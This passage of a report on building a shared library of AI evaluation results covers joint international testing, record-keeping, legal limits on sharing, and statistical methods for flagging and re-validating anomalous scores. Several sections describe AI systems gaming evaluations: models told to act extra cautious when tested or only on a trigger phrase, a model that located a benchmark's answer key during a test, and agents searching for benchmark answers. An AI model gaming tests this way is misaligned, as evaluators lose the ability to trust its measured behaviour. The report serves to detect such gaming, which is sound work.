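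The other part of the exercise covered hacking skills. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on Cybench and Intercode, two sets of challenges in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or a file. They first ran the tests with agreed settings to check that their set-ups matched, and then each varied different settings.

The choice of test had by far the largest effect. The models solved well over half of the Intercode tasks but only about a tenth of the Cybench ones. Changing the prompt or removing one tool made no significant difference, partly because the agents found ways around a missing tool. Raising the limit on the text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. More capable models may benefit from the larger limit, so anyone building a library shouldn't assume that these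 settings never matter.

In the statistical analysis, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F barely changed, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. Someone who filled in a library's records from the summary would attach the effect to the wrong model, which is a good reason to take records from logs.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed up with a joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary use, without any attacker. Since the pilot, institutes have mostly divided up the work in joint tests, with one running the tests and others grading them, or each taking a different setting. This is efficient and teaches them a lot about method. But measuring how much results vary between evaluators requires several institutes to run the same test separately, and the 2024 pilot is still the clearest example of that.

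### What the Network asks evaluators to record

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could make it easier for evaluators in different countries to compare results. The document was finished in July 2026 and is mainly for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It recommends that they record the exact model version, the provider that served it, the version of the evaluation code and all settings for prompts, answers and scoring. It also recommends that they keep complete logs, including those of any AI judge, and notes on settings they tried and rejected.

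Evaluators should also report the purpose of the test, the uncertainty of the result, the model's reasoning effort and whether its safeguards were switched on. If the model mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, they should report that too, since it might behave differently in real use. Most public records lack even basic settings, so following this advice would make a library much more useful.

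The document recommends that scoring should always use the same criteria and graders, but it allows the prompts and settings used to generate answers to vary between models if the aim is to find out the best that each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. The SQuAD2.0 results show the drawback of this flexibility, since two evaluators may disagree about how much effort is enough.

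The document recommends tuning prompts on separate questions from those used for the final score, so that prompts are not tailored to the final test. This could make results harder to compare. As a rule of thumb, the document suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With a 100-question test, this might leave only 20 questions for the final score, and a score of 75% on 20 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%. Two institutes that divided the questions separately would also report scores on different questions. The document recommends that evaluators record how they divided the questions, and a library should record this too.

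The document already recommends a simple use of precedents, in which evaluators compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published ones and investigate any substantial discrepancy. It doesn't define "substantial". An unreleased model may have no published scores, in which case the evaluator would have to rely on results from similar models, which a precedent library would provide.

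The document doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of agents and adversarial tests of safeguards, so it wouldn't fully cover the office agent from the earlier example. UK AISI reports that members will work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

Members also haven't settled which checks evaluators should prioritise when money is short, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants at the 2025 meeting in San Diego failed to agree on how flexible report templates should be. A flexible template can suit many kinds of test, but evaluators can only search and compare a library's records if those records share some fixed fields.

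### Equal scores, different verdicts

Two countries with the same result may properly reach different verdicts, because a verdict also depends on the threshold each country applies and the legal consequences of missing it. In the invented example below, three countries test the same office agent and find that it leaks private information in 3% of tasks.

| Country | Measured leak rate | Highest acceptable rate | Consequence of exceeding it | Verdict |
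|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 5% | Ban on sale | Allowed |
| B | 3% | 2% | Ban on sale | Refused |
| C | 3% | 2% | Public warning | Allowed, with a warning |

Country B might have a stricter limit than Country A because it expects hospitals to use the agent. Country C shares B's view of the risk, but its institute has no power to stop a sale. If a library stored only the verdicts, B's would look unusual, and someone might waste time checking its test. If it stored the measurement, threshold and consequence separately, users would see that the tests agree.

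Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and assume that matching verdicts mean consistent measurements. Suppose that A measures 1% and B measures 4%, and both approve the agent under a limit of 5%. Their measurements may still be inconsistent, so the institutes should compare their logs.

The law can also affect the measurement. One prompt in the second joint exercise tested whether a model would help someone misuse T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that this was no longer a valid test of misuse in Canada, where the copyright expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after Eliot's death. In the UK, copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, so the poem is protected until the end of 2035. The same response could therefore be a failure in the UK and harmless in Canada. A library that kept the response itself would let each country grade it under its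 own law.

Many real countries resemble C more than B. The August 2026 study *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* mapped provisions on subjects including risk assessment, prohibited uses and incident reporting, and found only 22% of them in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. Almost none of the evaluation bodies have the power to act on their findings.

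A shared library is more useful, but harder to fill, when evaluation institutes have limited powers. An institute that can't block a product may still influence buyers and other governments by using the library to show that a result is unusual. But if it can't require a test either, it depends on the cooperation of developers, who may prefer to submit their best results.

### What evaluators may lawfully share

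An authority in the EU can't freely share what it learns from a developer. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, and public and national security. Removing a developer's name would help only if the rest of the profile didn't reveal protected information.

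Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. This could be a legal basis for sharing some profiles. However, many institutes that test AI models are technical bodies without regulatory powers, and it is unclear whether they would count as regulators.

The Act also provides for a mostly public EU database of high-risk AI systems. In its planned form, it couldn't serve as a precedent library. Entries name the provider and the system and describe the system's purpose and status, but they don't have to include full test results. Entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

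Contracts also limit sharing, especially for unreleased models. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. If such an agreement makes test results confidential, the institute needs the developer's permission to put them in a library. Getting that permission in the original agreement would be easier than asking for it after an embarrassing result.

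Some information is too dangerous to publish, whoever owns it. ISED advises evaluators to keep weapons-related test questions and successful jailbreaking methods out of public reports. It suggests that they could send jailbreaking results securely to the developer or to government bodies such as the Network's members. They could share the weapons-related questions with carefully vetted recipients who need them, and tell everyone else how the questions were made and checked. This good-practice advice gives nobody a legal right to share the information, and a government could still classify a result or forbid its institute to send it abroad.

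A library could likewise offer different levels of access. The public might see that a model had an unusual result on a cybersecurity test, approved institutes might also see the score and settings, and only the original evaluator would hold the logs. But the institutes with the least access would be least able to check whether a comparison was fair.

### Who tests first

Evaluators in different countries also have unequal access to the models. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays the report and adds that neither company had responded to a request for confirmation. A senior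 American official told Politico that this was the policy for "every new frontier model that comes out". The institute has usually tested such models before release.

The reported request was about the order of testing, so it didn't rule out a later British test. An institute can test the public version of a model after release, but it may then lack the special access that developers sometimes give official testers, such as a version without safeguards. Belonging to the same network doesn't guarantee equal access. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, had already said in February 2026 that its AI centre would keep advocating for American interests in the Network.

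A shared library would then get its first profiles of the newest American models from a single government, and nobody else could quickly check them. When institutes tested Llama 3.1 in 2024, they found by comparing results that a GSM8K score of 89.9% was wrong. If only Singapore had tested the model, that score might have stayed on record.

Delays would also make reference groups out of date. Suppose the latest agents in the library complete 60% to 75% of a set of tasks, and a British evaluator tests a new one that completes 88%. The library might flag this result as an outlier. The US institute may already have tested five similar agents that scored between 85% and 90%, but the British evaluator can't know that if those profiles are still confidential. Each profile should therefore show the test date and the kind of access the evaluator had, and the library should warn users when a reference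 group has no recent models.

Unequal access would weaken anonymity too. If a profile came from an American institute in September 2026 and described an unreleased frontier model, a well-informed reader would be able to narrow it down to a few candidates. The custodian could hide the date and the evaluator's country, but other evaluators need that information to judge whether the comparison is fair.

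## How can earlier profiles show that a new result is an outlier?

Earlier profiles show how much results normally vary, so an evaluator can use them to calculate whether a new result is unusually far from the rest. The statistical methods for this are well established, but AI evaluators rarely have many comparable profiles, and a small or badly chosen set of profiles can mislead them.

### Choosing the reference group

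The choice of reference group determines which errors a comparison can reveal.

| Reference group | What an outlier may reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The same system, tested by several evaluators | A mistake or an unusual setting at one evaluator | An error that all the evaluators share, such as a wrong answer key |
| Similar systems on the same test | A score that is implausible for this type of system, perhaps because of contamination or incomplete logs | A bug in a harness that everyone uses |
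| One system's scores on several tests | A score that doesn't fit the others, perhaps because the model had seen that test's answers | A problem that affects every test, such as a provider serving a weaker model |

Results are easiest to interpret when several evaluators test the same system, because a large gap between their results must come from the testing. Singapore's faulty GSM8K score was discovered this way. But public records contain few such repeated tests.

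Similar systems are much easier to find. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes a public index that uses 59 benchmarks to place 264 named models on one scale. The drawback of comparing a new result with earlier ones is that a real improvement looks just as unusual as a mistake.

The evaluator also has to decide how similar earlier profiles must be to the new one. Suppose a library holds profiles of thirty office agents. An institute that wants the same scaffold, the same language and a test date within the past six months might be left with four. If it accepts all thirty, it has more data, but differences between scaffolds could be large enough to hide a ten-point error.

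Making more than one comparison often helps. If a score is high for the model tested but ordinary for similar models, the evaluator's set-up is the first thing to check. If several evaluators get the same high score and it is far above those of similar models, an error by one evaluator is unlikely, and contamination or real progress becomes more plausible.

### Six evaluators and one high score

Suppose six evaluators test one model on 400 questions and get 61%, 63%, 62%, 64%, 60% and 74%. The last score looks wrong, but one of the most common checks would miss it.

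That check uses the z-score, which is a result's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the results are). A common rule flags any result with a z-score above 3. Here the average is 64 and the standard deviation is 5.1, so the result of 74 has a z-score of 10 ÷ 5.1 = 1.96, and the rule does not flag it.

The rule could never have flagged the high score, because that score raises the average and, more importantly, the standard deviation used to judge it. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) explains that with *n* results, no z-score can exceed (*n* − 1)/√*n*. For six results the limit is 2.04. Even if the sixth evaluator had reported 100%, the z-score would have been 2.03. A z-score of 3 requires at least eleven results.

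Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend a robust score, which uses medians because one extreme value hardly affects them:

robust score = 0.6745 × (result − median) ÷ MAD

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the results from their own median. The factor 0.6745 puts the score on roughly the same scale as a z-score when the data follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In the example, the median is 62.5 and the distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 11.5. Their median is 1.5, so the robust score for 74 is 0.6745 × 11.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 5.2, well above the suggested cutoff of 3.5.

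Another solution is to keep the z-score and lower the cutoff for small groups. NIST's *Grubbs' Test for Outliers* gives a formula that puts the cutoff for six results at about 1.89 for a 5% chance of a false alarm. The z-score of the 74% result just exceeds this. However, Grubbs' test is designed for a single outlier. If the evaluator that got 60% had made the same mistake and also got 74%, the two high scores would each have a z-score of 1.27, and the test would flag neither. Each would have a robust score of 3.54, just high enough to be flagged.

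The robust score has weaknesses too. If more than half the evaluators report exactly the same score, the MAD is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero. Small groups also produce false alarms. In Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations with ten ordinary results per group, a cutoff of 3.41 flagged at least one result in about 10% of groups, and the rate is probably higher with six results.

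Neither score is much use with only three results. On GSM8K, Singapore got 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. Singapore's robust score is −2.1, which isn't far enough from zero for a flag, and a z-score can't go below −1.15 when there are only three results. Yet the gap between Singapore and the average of the other two was about six times what chance alone would typically produce with 1,319 questions. To use that fact, an evaluator needs a model of how much results should differ.

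### How much disagreement is normal

Results differ partly because of chance and partly because evaluators do things differently. A random-effects model separates the two:

*yᵢ* = *μ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*

Here *yᵢ* is the score that evaluator *i* reports, and *μ* is the average score that evaluators of this kind would get. The term *uᵢ* is the effect of the evaluator's own prompts, harness and settings. Its standard deviation, *τ*, is the between-evaluator spread. The term *eᵢ* is the sampling error from using a limited number of questions. Its standard deviation, *σ*, can be calculated directly. For a model that gets about 62% on 400 questions, it is √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400), or 2.4 percentage points.

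A prediction interval then gives the range in which the next evaluator's score should fall. If *k* evaluators have an average score of *m*, and *τ* is known from many earlier comparisons, the 95% interval is:

*m* ± 1.96 × √((*τ*² + *σ*²) × (1 + 1/*k*))

In the example, the first five evaluators have an average of 62. The interval for a sixth depends heavily on the between-evaluator spread.

| Between-evaluator spread (*τ*) | 95% prediction interval | Is 74% an outlier? |
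|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 57% to 67% | Yes |
| 3 points | 54% to 70% | Yes |
| 6 points | 48% to 76% | No |

The first five scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, less than the 2.4 expected from sampling error alone, so the best estimate of *τ* is zero. An estimate from five evaluators is very uncertain, so a careful analyst would replace 1.96 with about 2.78, which widens the interval to 55%–69% but still excludes the 74. If *τ* were 6, five scores would be this close together less than 1% of the time.

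But the sixth evaluator may have worked under different rules. In the Network's first joint test, the three institutes chose their own prompts for SQuAD2.0, and their scores had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If the first five evaluators shared a prompt and the sixth wrote its own, we can infer little from the five's close agreement about how far the sixth score should be from theirs. A library would need separate estimates of *τ* for tests with agreed settings and tests where evaluators choose their own. Any noise the custodian added to protect privacy would widen the intervals further.

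The calculation must also exclude the new score. Including the 74 raises the standard deviation to 5.1 and gives an interval for another result of about 50% to 78%, so the suspicious score would look acceptable.

The formula assumes that each evaluator drew its own questions. If all six used the same 400, an unusually hard set would lower every score, and the differences between evaluators should be smaller. A better statistical model in that case uses individual answers and includes an effect for each question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this for several language models on one evaluation, and uses a single overall statistical test for differences to limit false alarms. It also reports that its first attempt at such a model went wrong, because the results are reliable only if the analyst specifies the random effects correctly.

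Governments have started to recommend such methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, uses related models to divide the variation in results among its sources and to estimate how hard each question is. The UK's AI Security Institute has developed HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions within subject areas. The institute warns that conventional methods often ignore these levels and so over- or underestimate what a model can do.

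### Ordinary scores in an unusual combination

A profile can combine scores in a very unusual way even when each score is ordinary. Suppose scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.9, so models that do well on one nearly always do well on the other. A new model scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first test and 1.5 below on the second. About one model in eight is at least this far from average on any given test, so neither score alone would attract attention.

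The difference between the two standardised scores is 3. With a correlation of 0.9, such differences have a standard deviation of only √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or 0.45, so this one is 6.7 standard deviations from zero. Mahalanobis distance is a general way to measure this. For two standardised scores *z*₁ and *z*₂ with correlation *ρ*, its square is:

*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

For the new model, *D*² is 8.55 ÷ 0.19 = 45. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only 1% of models should exceed 9.2. A model at +1.5 on both tests would have a *D*² of 2.4.

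The result depends strongly on the correlation. For scores of +1.5 and −1.5, *D*² is:

| Correlation between the tests | *D*² | Above the 1% cutoff of 9.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | No |
| 0.5 | 9.0 | No |
| 0.73 | 16.7 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 45 | Yes |

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of public benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Some safety tests are more closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' estimated abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure whether models refuse harmful requests.

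They also found a correlation as strong as −0.77 between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A model 1.5 standard deviations above average on both would have a *D*² of about 20. Developers want this combination, so being flagged as unusual is not a sign that a model is bad.

Mahalanobis distance needs a lot of data, because a profile with eight scores involves 28 correlations and thirty earlier profiles would give only rough estimates of them. The correlations may also be too high for the comparison being made. Epoch warns that a benchmark with results for both very old and very new models will tend to correlate strongly with others like it, because the new models are better at nearly everything. Among models released in the same year, the correlation might be 0.6 instead of 0.9, which would reduce the *D*² of 45 to 11.

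Predicting scores is more flexible when profiles have many gaps. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though 77% of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. Two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models tested on the same benchmarks. The paper's software, BenchPress, uses these factors to predict the missing scores. When the researchers hid known scores, half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual values.

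Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed BenchPress to save money on testing, but an evaluator could also use it to look for outliers by hiding a new score, predicting it from the model's other scores and comparing the two. A gap of five points would mean little, since about half of the predictions are off by nearly that much or more. They also note that repeating a test can shift a score by 1 to 3 points and changing the harness can shift it by more than 5. BenchPress provides a 90% prediction interval for each score, which would be a better basis for flagging outliers.

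A library would often be used to check new models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested score predictions for 27 models, using only data from models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when the software had one of the new model's scores and 4.8 points when it had five. These figures slightly understate the error, because the calculation counts the known scores as predictions with no error. Accuracy also depends on having similar models and closely related tests in the data, so the systems least like those already in the library would be the hardest to check.

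### Patterns in the individual answers

If evaluators share answers to individual questions, they can look for strange patterns within a single test. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, treats each model as a test-taker with a certain ability. The version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used gives the probability of a correct answer as:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

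Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is two units higher than difficulty, the probability is 88% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 98% for one with a discrimination of 2. In a safety test, a "correct" answer is a safe one.

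A person-fit check tests whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible for its ability. Suppose a test has five easy questions and five hard ones, and a model of a given ability answers each easy question correctly 90% of the time and each hard one 10% of the time. Model A gets all the easy questions right and all the hard ones wrong. Model B gets three easy and two hard ones right. Both score 50%, but Model B's pattern is much less likely for a model of that ability.

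The person-fit statistic *l_z* measures how well a model's pattern of answers fits its estimated ability. The analyst calculates the logarithm of the probability of the exact pattern, subtracts the value expected for a model of that ability and divides by the standard deviation. Very low values are suspicious. Model A's *l_z* is +1.1 and Model B's is −3.2.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had instructed to be as cautious as possible because the models were being evaluated. Such a model looks safer in the test than it would be in normal use. The researchers used 196 questions from HarmBench and set the cutoff so that the check would wrongly flag 10% of genuine models.

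| When the model became more cautious | Share of runs flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every question | 35% |

When a model is more cautious than usual on every question, it answers like a model that is always that cautious, so its answer pattern often looks normal and a person-fit check can miss the change. The researchers therefore compared the model's estimated ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. This comparison flagged 84% of the runs that were hardest to catch with person-fit, and the two checks together flagged 94% to 97% of runs of every kind.

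An anonymised library could supply the earlier estimate only if the custodian used its private key to find the right model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested only models that followed simple instructions, not models trained to avoid detection, which could be much harder to catch.

Analysts often choose a cutoff for *l_z* by assuming that it follows a standard normal distribution, but *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) points out that this assumption is wrong when they have to estimate the test-taker's ability from the same answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoided the problem by taking their cutoff from the results of 171 real models.

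A single cutoff may still flag too many weak models. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applied a similar statistic to medical tests, found that models of low ability were disproportionately likely to have strange answer patterns. Guessing may be one reason, since a model that guesses will get some hard questions right and some easy ones wrong. A library could set separate cutoffs for different levels of ability.

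Question difficulties may not carry over between languages either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that 21% of MMLU questions in Spanish and 69% in Swahili were significantly easier or harder than in English for models of the same overall ability. An institute that used difficulties estimated in English to check a model's answers in Swahili could mistake the effects of translation for strange behaviour by the model.

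### Are verdicts consistent?

The custodian could check verdicts as well as scores by counting how often similar profiles with the same intended use and legal thresholds received different verdicts. But that count means little without a baseline, because assessors may disagree even about the same system.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the few baselines for AI agents. It assigns a released agent to one of eight levels, from 0 to 7 stripes, according to how well the agent's developers have built in safeguards. Software collects evidence from the agent's code and documentation, a panel of three AI judges rates up to 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level. Some capabilities act as gates, so an agent with a weak or unproven safeguard in one of them can't reach a higher level, however good its other ratings are.

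Naik and colleagues assessed 30 public agents and repeated many of the assessments.

| What changed in the repeat | Same level | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The panel and, for most agents, the evidence file | 11 of 22 | 0.09 |
| Only the panel | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| The panel, with access strictly limited to the same evidence file | 27 of 30 | 0.79 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Nearly all the agents were at level 0 or 1, so two panels would often agree by chance. In the first row, chance alone would produce about 45% agreement, and the panels reached 50%.

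The ratings were much more stable than the levels. Even when the evidence file changed, panels that both rated a capability gave it the same rating 84% of the time. But sometimes one panel declined to rate a capability because the relevant code wasn't in its file, and a missing rating on a gate could change the level. In the main assessment, 22 gate ratings were missing, and in every case the material the judges had asked for was in the agent's public release but not in the evidence file.

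This suggests that some verdicts seem inconsistent because assessors saw different evidence, rather than because they judged it differently. A library would therefore need to record what each assessor saw. It would also need to record the exact decision rule, because 13 of the 30 levels changed when Naik and colleagues relaxed the safety gate by one point on the rating scale.

The evidence is limited. The eight agents in the second row were not a random sample, and even with eight agreements out of eight, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 37%. All the judges in these comparisons were Claude models, so they may have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. Nobody has compared their ratings with those of human experts.

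### How many flags would be false?

Most flags could be false alarms even if the check is fairly accurate. Suppose a library receives 1,000 results, of which 20 are wrong, and its check flags 80% of the wrong results and 5% of the sound ones. The check would then flag 16 wrong results and 49 sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound results | 49 | 931 | 980 |
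| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong results and 5% of sound ones. If 20 of 1,000 results are wrong, it flags 65, but only 16 of those are actually wrong, because sound results are so much more common. If 100 are wrong, it flags 125, and 80 of those are actually wrong. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, because no one has measured how often AI evaluation results are wrong.

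A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more errors. If it caught 60% of the wrong results and flagged 1% of the sound ones, it would flag about 22 results, 12 of them correctly, and miss eight errors. The better choice depends on how much re-validation costs and how much harm an unnoticed error could do. The strict cutoff might be enough for a cheap test of office skills, but for a test of whether a model can help make weapons, checking 49 sound results would probably be worth it to catch four more errors.

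Running more checks makes a false alarm more likely. If the custodian checks eight scores in each profile and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound profile has a 34% chance of at least one flag if the checks are independent. Searching a large library for its most unusual profile has a similar effect. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single ordinary result has only a 0.1% chance of being at least three standard deviations above average, but the highest of 100 ordinary results has a 13% chance.

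The custodian could measure the error rates by recording what happened after each flag. It would also need to re-validate a random sample of results that weren't flagged to learn about errors the check missed.

False alarms are tolerable if a flag leads only to a closer look. Iglewicz and Hoaglin accept loose rules for choosing which results to investigate, but want formal and conservative ones for discarding data. NIST also advises against deleting an outlier without a reason to think it is wrong. A library that automatically removed flagged results would make its reference groups look more uniform than they are, and would be even more likely to flag the next unusual but sound result.

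Scores near 0% or 100% need particular care, because a change of a few points can be very large in relative terms. Suppose the office agent that broke a safety rule in only 1% of its actions has a reference group with a median of 9%, and half of the agents in that group are between 7% and 11%. Its robust score is then −2.7, which is too close to zero to be flagged. But if the custodian first converts each rate *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), the robust score is about −6. BenchPress uses the same conversion for percentage scores.

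### Related models are not independent evidence

Thirty profiles may contain much less information than thirty profiles of unrelated systems would. Developers release the same model in several sizes and versions, and others adapt it further, so many systems share training data and behave similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one general dimension accounts for most of the differences in benchmark scores. Much of the remaining pattern distinguished Anthropic's Claude models from the others.

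The usual correction for groups of equal size is:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

The effective number of independent profiles is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of profiles, *m* is the number in each family and *r* is the correlation within families. If thirty profiles come from five families of six models, and *r* is 0.8, the effective number is 30 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 6. An evaluator who treated them as thirty independent results would be too confident about the average for this kind of system, and might flag a sound result from a new developer just because its model belonged to a different family.

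Existing data are concentrated among a few developers. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies developed 23 of the 24 AI systems with the most results in Every Eval Ever. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of safety tests, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

An analyst can correct for this by giving each family equal weight or by adding a family effect to the random-effects model, which already has an effect for each evaluator. Both methods require the custodian to record which profiles belong to the same family. The custodian could use a code such as "family 7" instead of a name, although linking several profiles would still give readers more clues about the developer.

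### When precedents become too old

The faster models improve, the sooner a reference group becomes misleading. Suppose scores on a test rise by two points a month, and a library's profiles are nine months old on average, with a mean score of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. A typical new model would score 78%, which is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the custodian would flag it.

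The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong result because it looks normal, is more dangerous. If a bug cut the new model's score from 78% to 62%, the result would look ordinary beside earlier profiles, so nobody would investigate. A regulator might then conclude that the model was much less capable than it was.

Using only recent profiles makes the reference group smaller, so the custodian could instead keep the older ones and fit a trend to the scores. If the trend predicts 78% for a model released this month, the custodian should flag a score of 62%, which is 16 points lower. This works only while the trend continues, so a sudden jump in ability would still produce outliers. The trend for capability also may not apply to safety, where newer models don't always do better. The custodian should compare systems by release date and record the test date separately, because someone may test a model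 long after its release.

A fixed expiry date is sometimes simpler. Naik and colleagues require a new assessment before anyone reuses a result that is more than twelve months old, and they never carry a result over to a new release of the agent. Ratings based on actual runs expire even sooner, when the online model behind the agent changes. A precedent library could keep expired profiles for studying trends but exclude them from the reference groups for new results.

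## Why do unusual results arise, and how can they be re-validated?

An unusual result can come from a fault in the test, from the way the model behaved during it, or from a real change in what AI can do. Re-validation starts with low-effort checks of the existing record and moves to new test runs only if those checks don't explain the result.

| Cause | Usual effect on the score | Trace |
|---|---|---|
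| Fault in scoring, or in the service that runs the model | Usually lower | Empty, cut-off or misread answers |
| Different test items | Higher or lower | Questions that don't match those in other runs |
| Contamination | Higher | Lower scores on new questions of the same kind |
| Weak or unequal elicitation | Lower | Runs that end at a time or spending limit |
| Cheating on the test | Higher | Searches for the benchmark or its answers |
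| Recognition of the test | Usually safer behaviour | Different behaviour when the test looks like ordinary use |
| Real change in capability | Higher or lower | A result that persists across evaluators and set-ups |

### Faults and mismatched questions

Some of the clearest examples of faults come from Batzner and colleagues' attempt to reproduce published results from the HELM harness. They ran three small language models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks and compared the scores with HELM's item by item for each of the 42 model-benchmark pairs.

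Each item was given a fingerprint, calculated from the text of its prompt and correct answer, to make sure the comparisons used the same questions. This worked in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The three failures were all on Entity-Matching, a benchmark made from pairs of products. Both sides had 1,000 pairs with the same numbering, but they had no pairs in common.

HELM picks the pairs at random from a table, using a fixed seed (a number that makes random choices repeatable). A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had ordered the table's rows differently, so the same seed selected different products. An evaluator who matched the items by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

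In another case, the rerun contradicted a published score. HELM gave Pythia a score of 0 on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a set of reasoning problems in everyday language, and recorded only empty answers. In the rerun, Pythia scored low but above zero. The original HELM files showed that Pythia had written something every time, but each answer began with a line break. HELM's settings treated the line break as the end of the answer, so the software deleted everything after it. HELM had apparently run Pythia through a commercial service, while Batzner and colleagues ran it locally, and they attribute the difference to the service.

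An outlier check might not have flagged that zero score, since a weak model could plausibly fail every problem. Counting the empty answers would have caught it.

Other disagreements are harmless. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sides' scores matched on about 92% of items for each model. The test settings deliberately make answers random, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of succeeding on an item, the chance that two independent runs agree is:

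*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If the chance *p* of a correct answer is 4% for every item, two sound runs would agree on about 92% of items, nearly always because both failed. A library should therefore compare item-level agreement with the level expected by chance, not with 100%. The WikiFact comparison was also slightly uneven, because HELM had stored one answer per question and the rerun stored five.

Some smaller disagreements, mostly with Pythia, remain unexplained. All three models date from 2023, and the exercise included no agents, so it can't show how often current results would fail to reproduce.

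### High scores that a repeat may not correct

A contaminated model will probably get the same high score if an evaluator repeats the test with the same questions, so new questions of the same kind are a better check. Raza and colleagues name a second benchmark for most of the abilities they measure. For example, they recommend MMLU-Pro if a model has already seen MMLU.

Comparing evaluators' scores can make contamination a less likely explanation. In the earlier example, five evaluators scored a model between 60% and 64%, and a sixth scored it at 74%. If all six used the same questions, contamination should have raised all six scores. Contamination is a plausible explanation for the gap only if the sixth evaluator used different questions.

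A model can also find the answers during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from contamination, in which the answers come from the model's training data. Rescoring would not reveal the problem, since the answers were correct.

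Transcripts can reveal cheating. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that inspecting logs revealed agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has also found cheating in its own evaluations. CAISI used AI tools to search the transcripts for examples, which it then fixed (*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*).

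### Low scores caused by the limits of the test

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that fixed computing budgets can systematically understate agents' capability, after testing agents with large budgets on cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic tasks and healthcare. A new agent tested on a small budget could therefore look unusually weak compared with earlier agents in a library that were tested on large budgets.

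In Narayanan's study of nine models and nine benchmarks, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the highest effort setting produces the best score.

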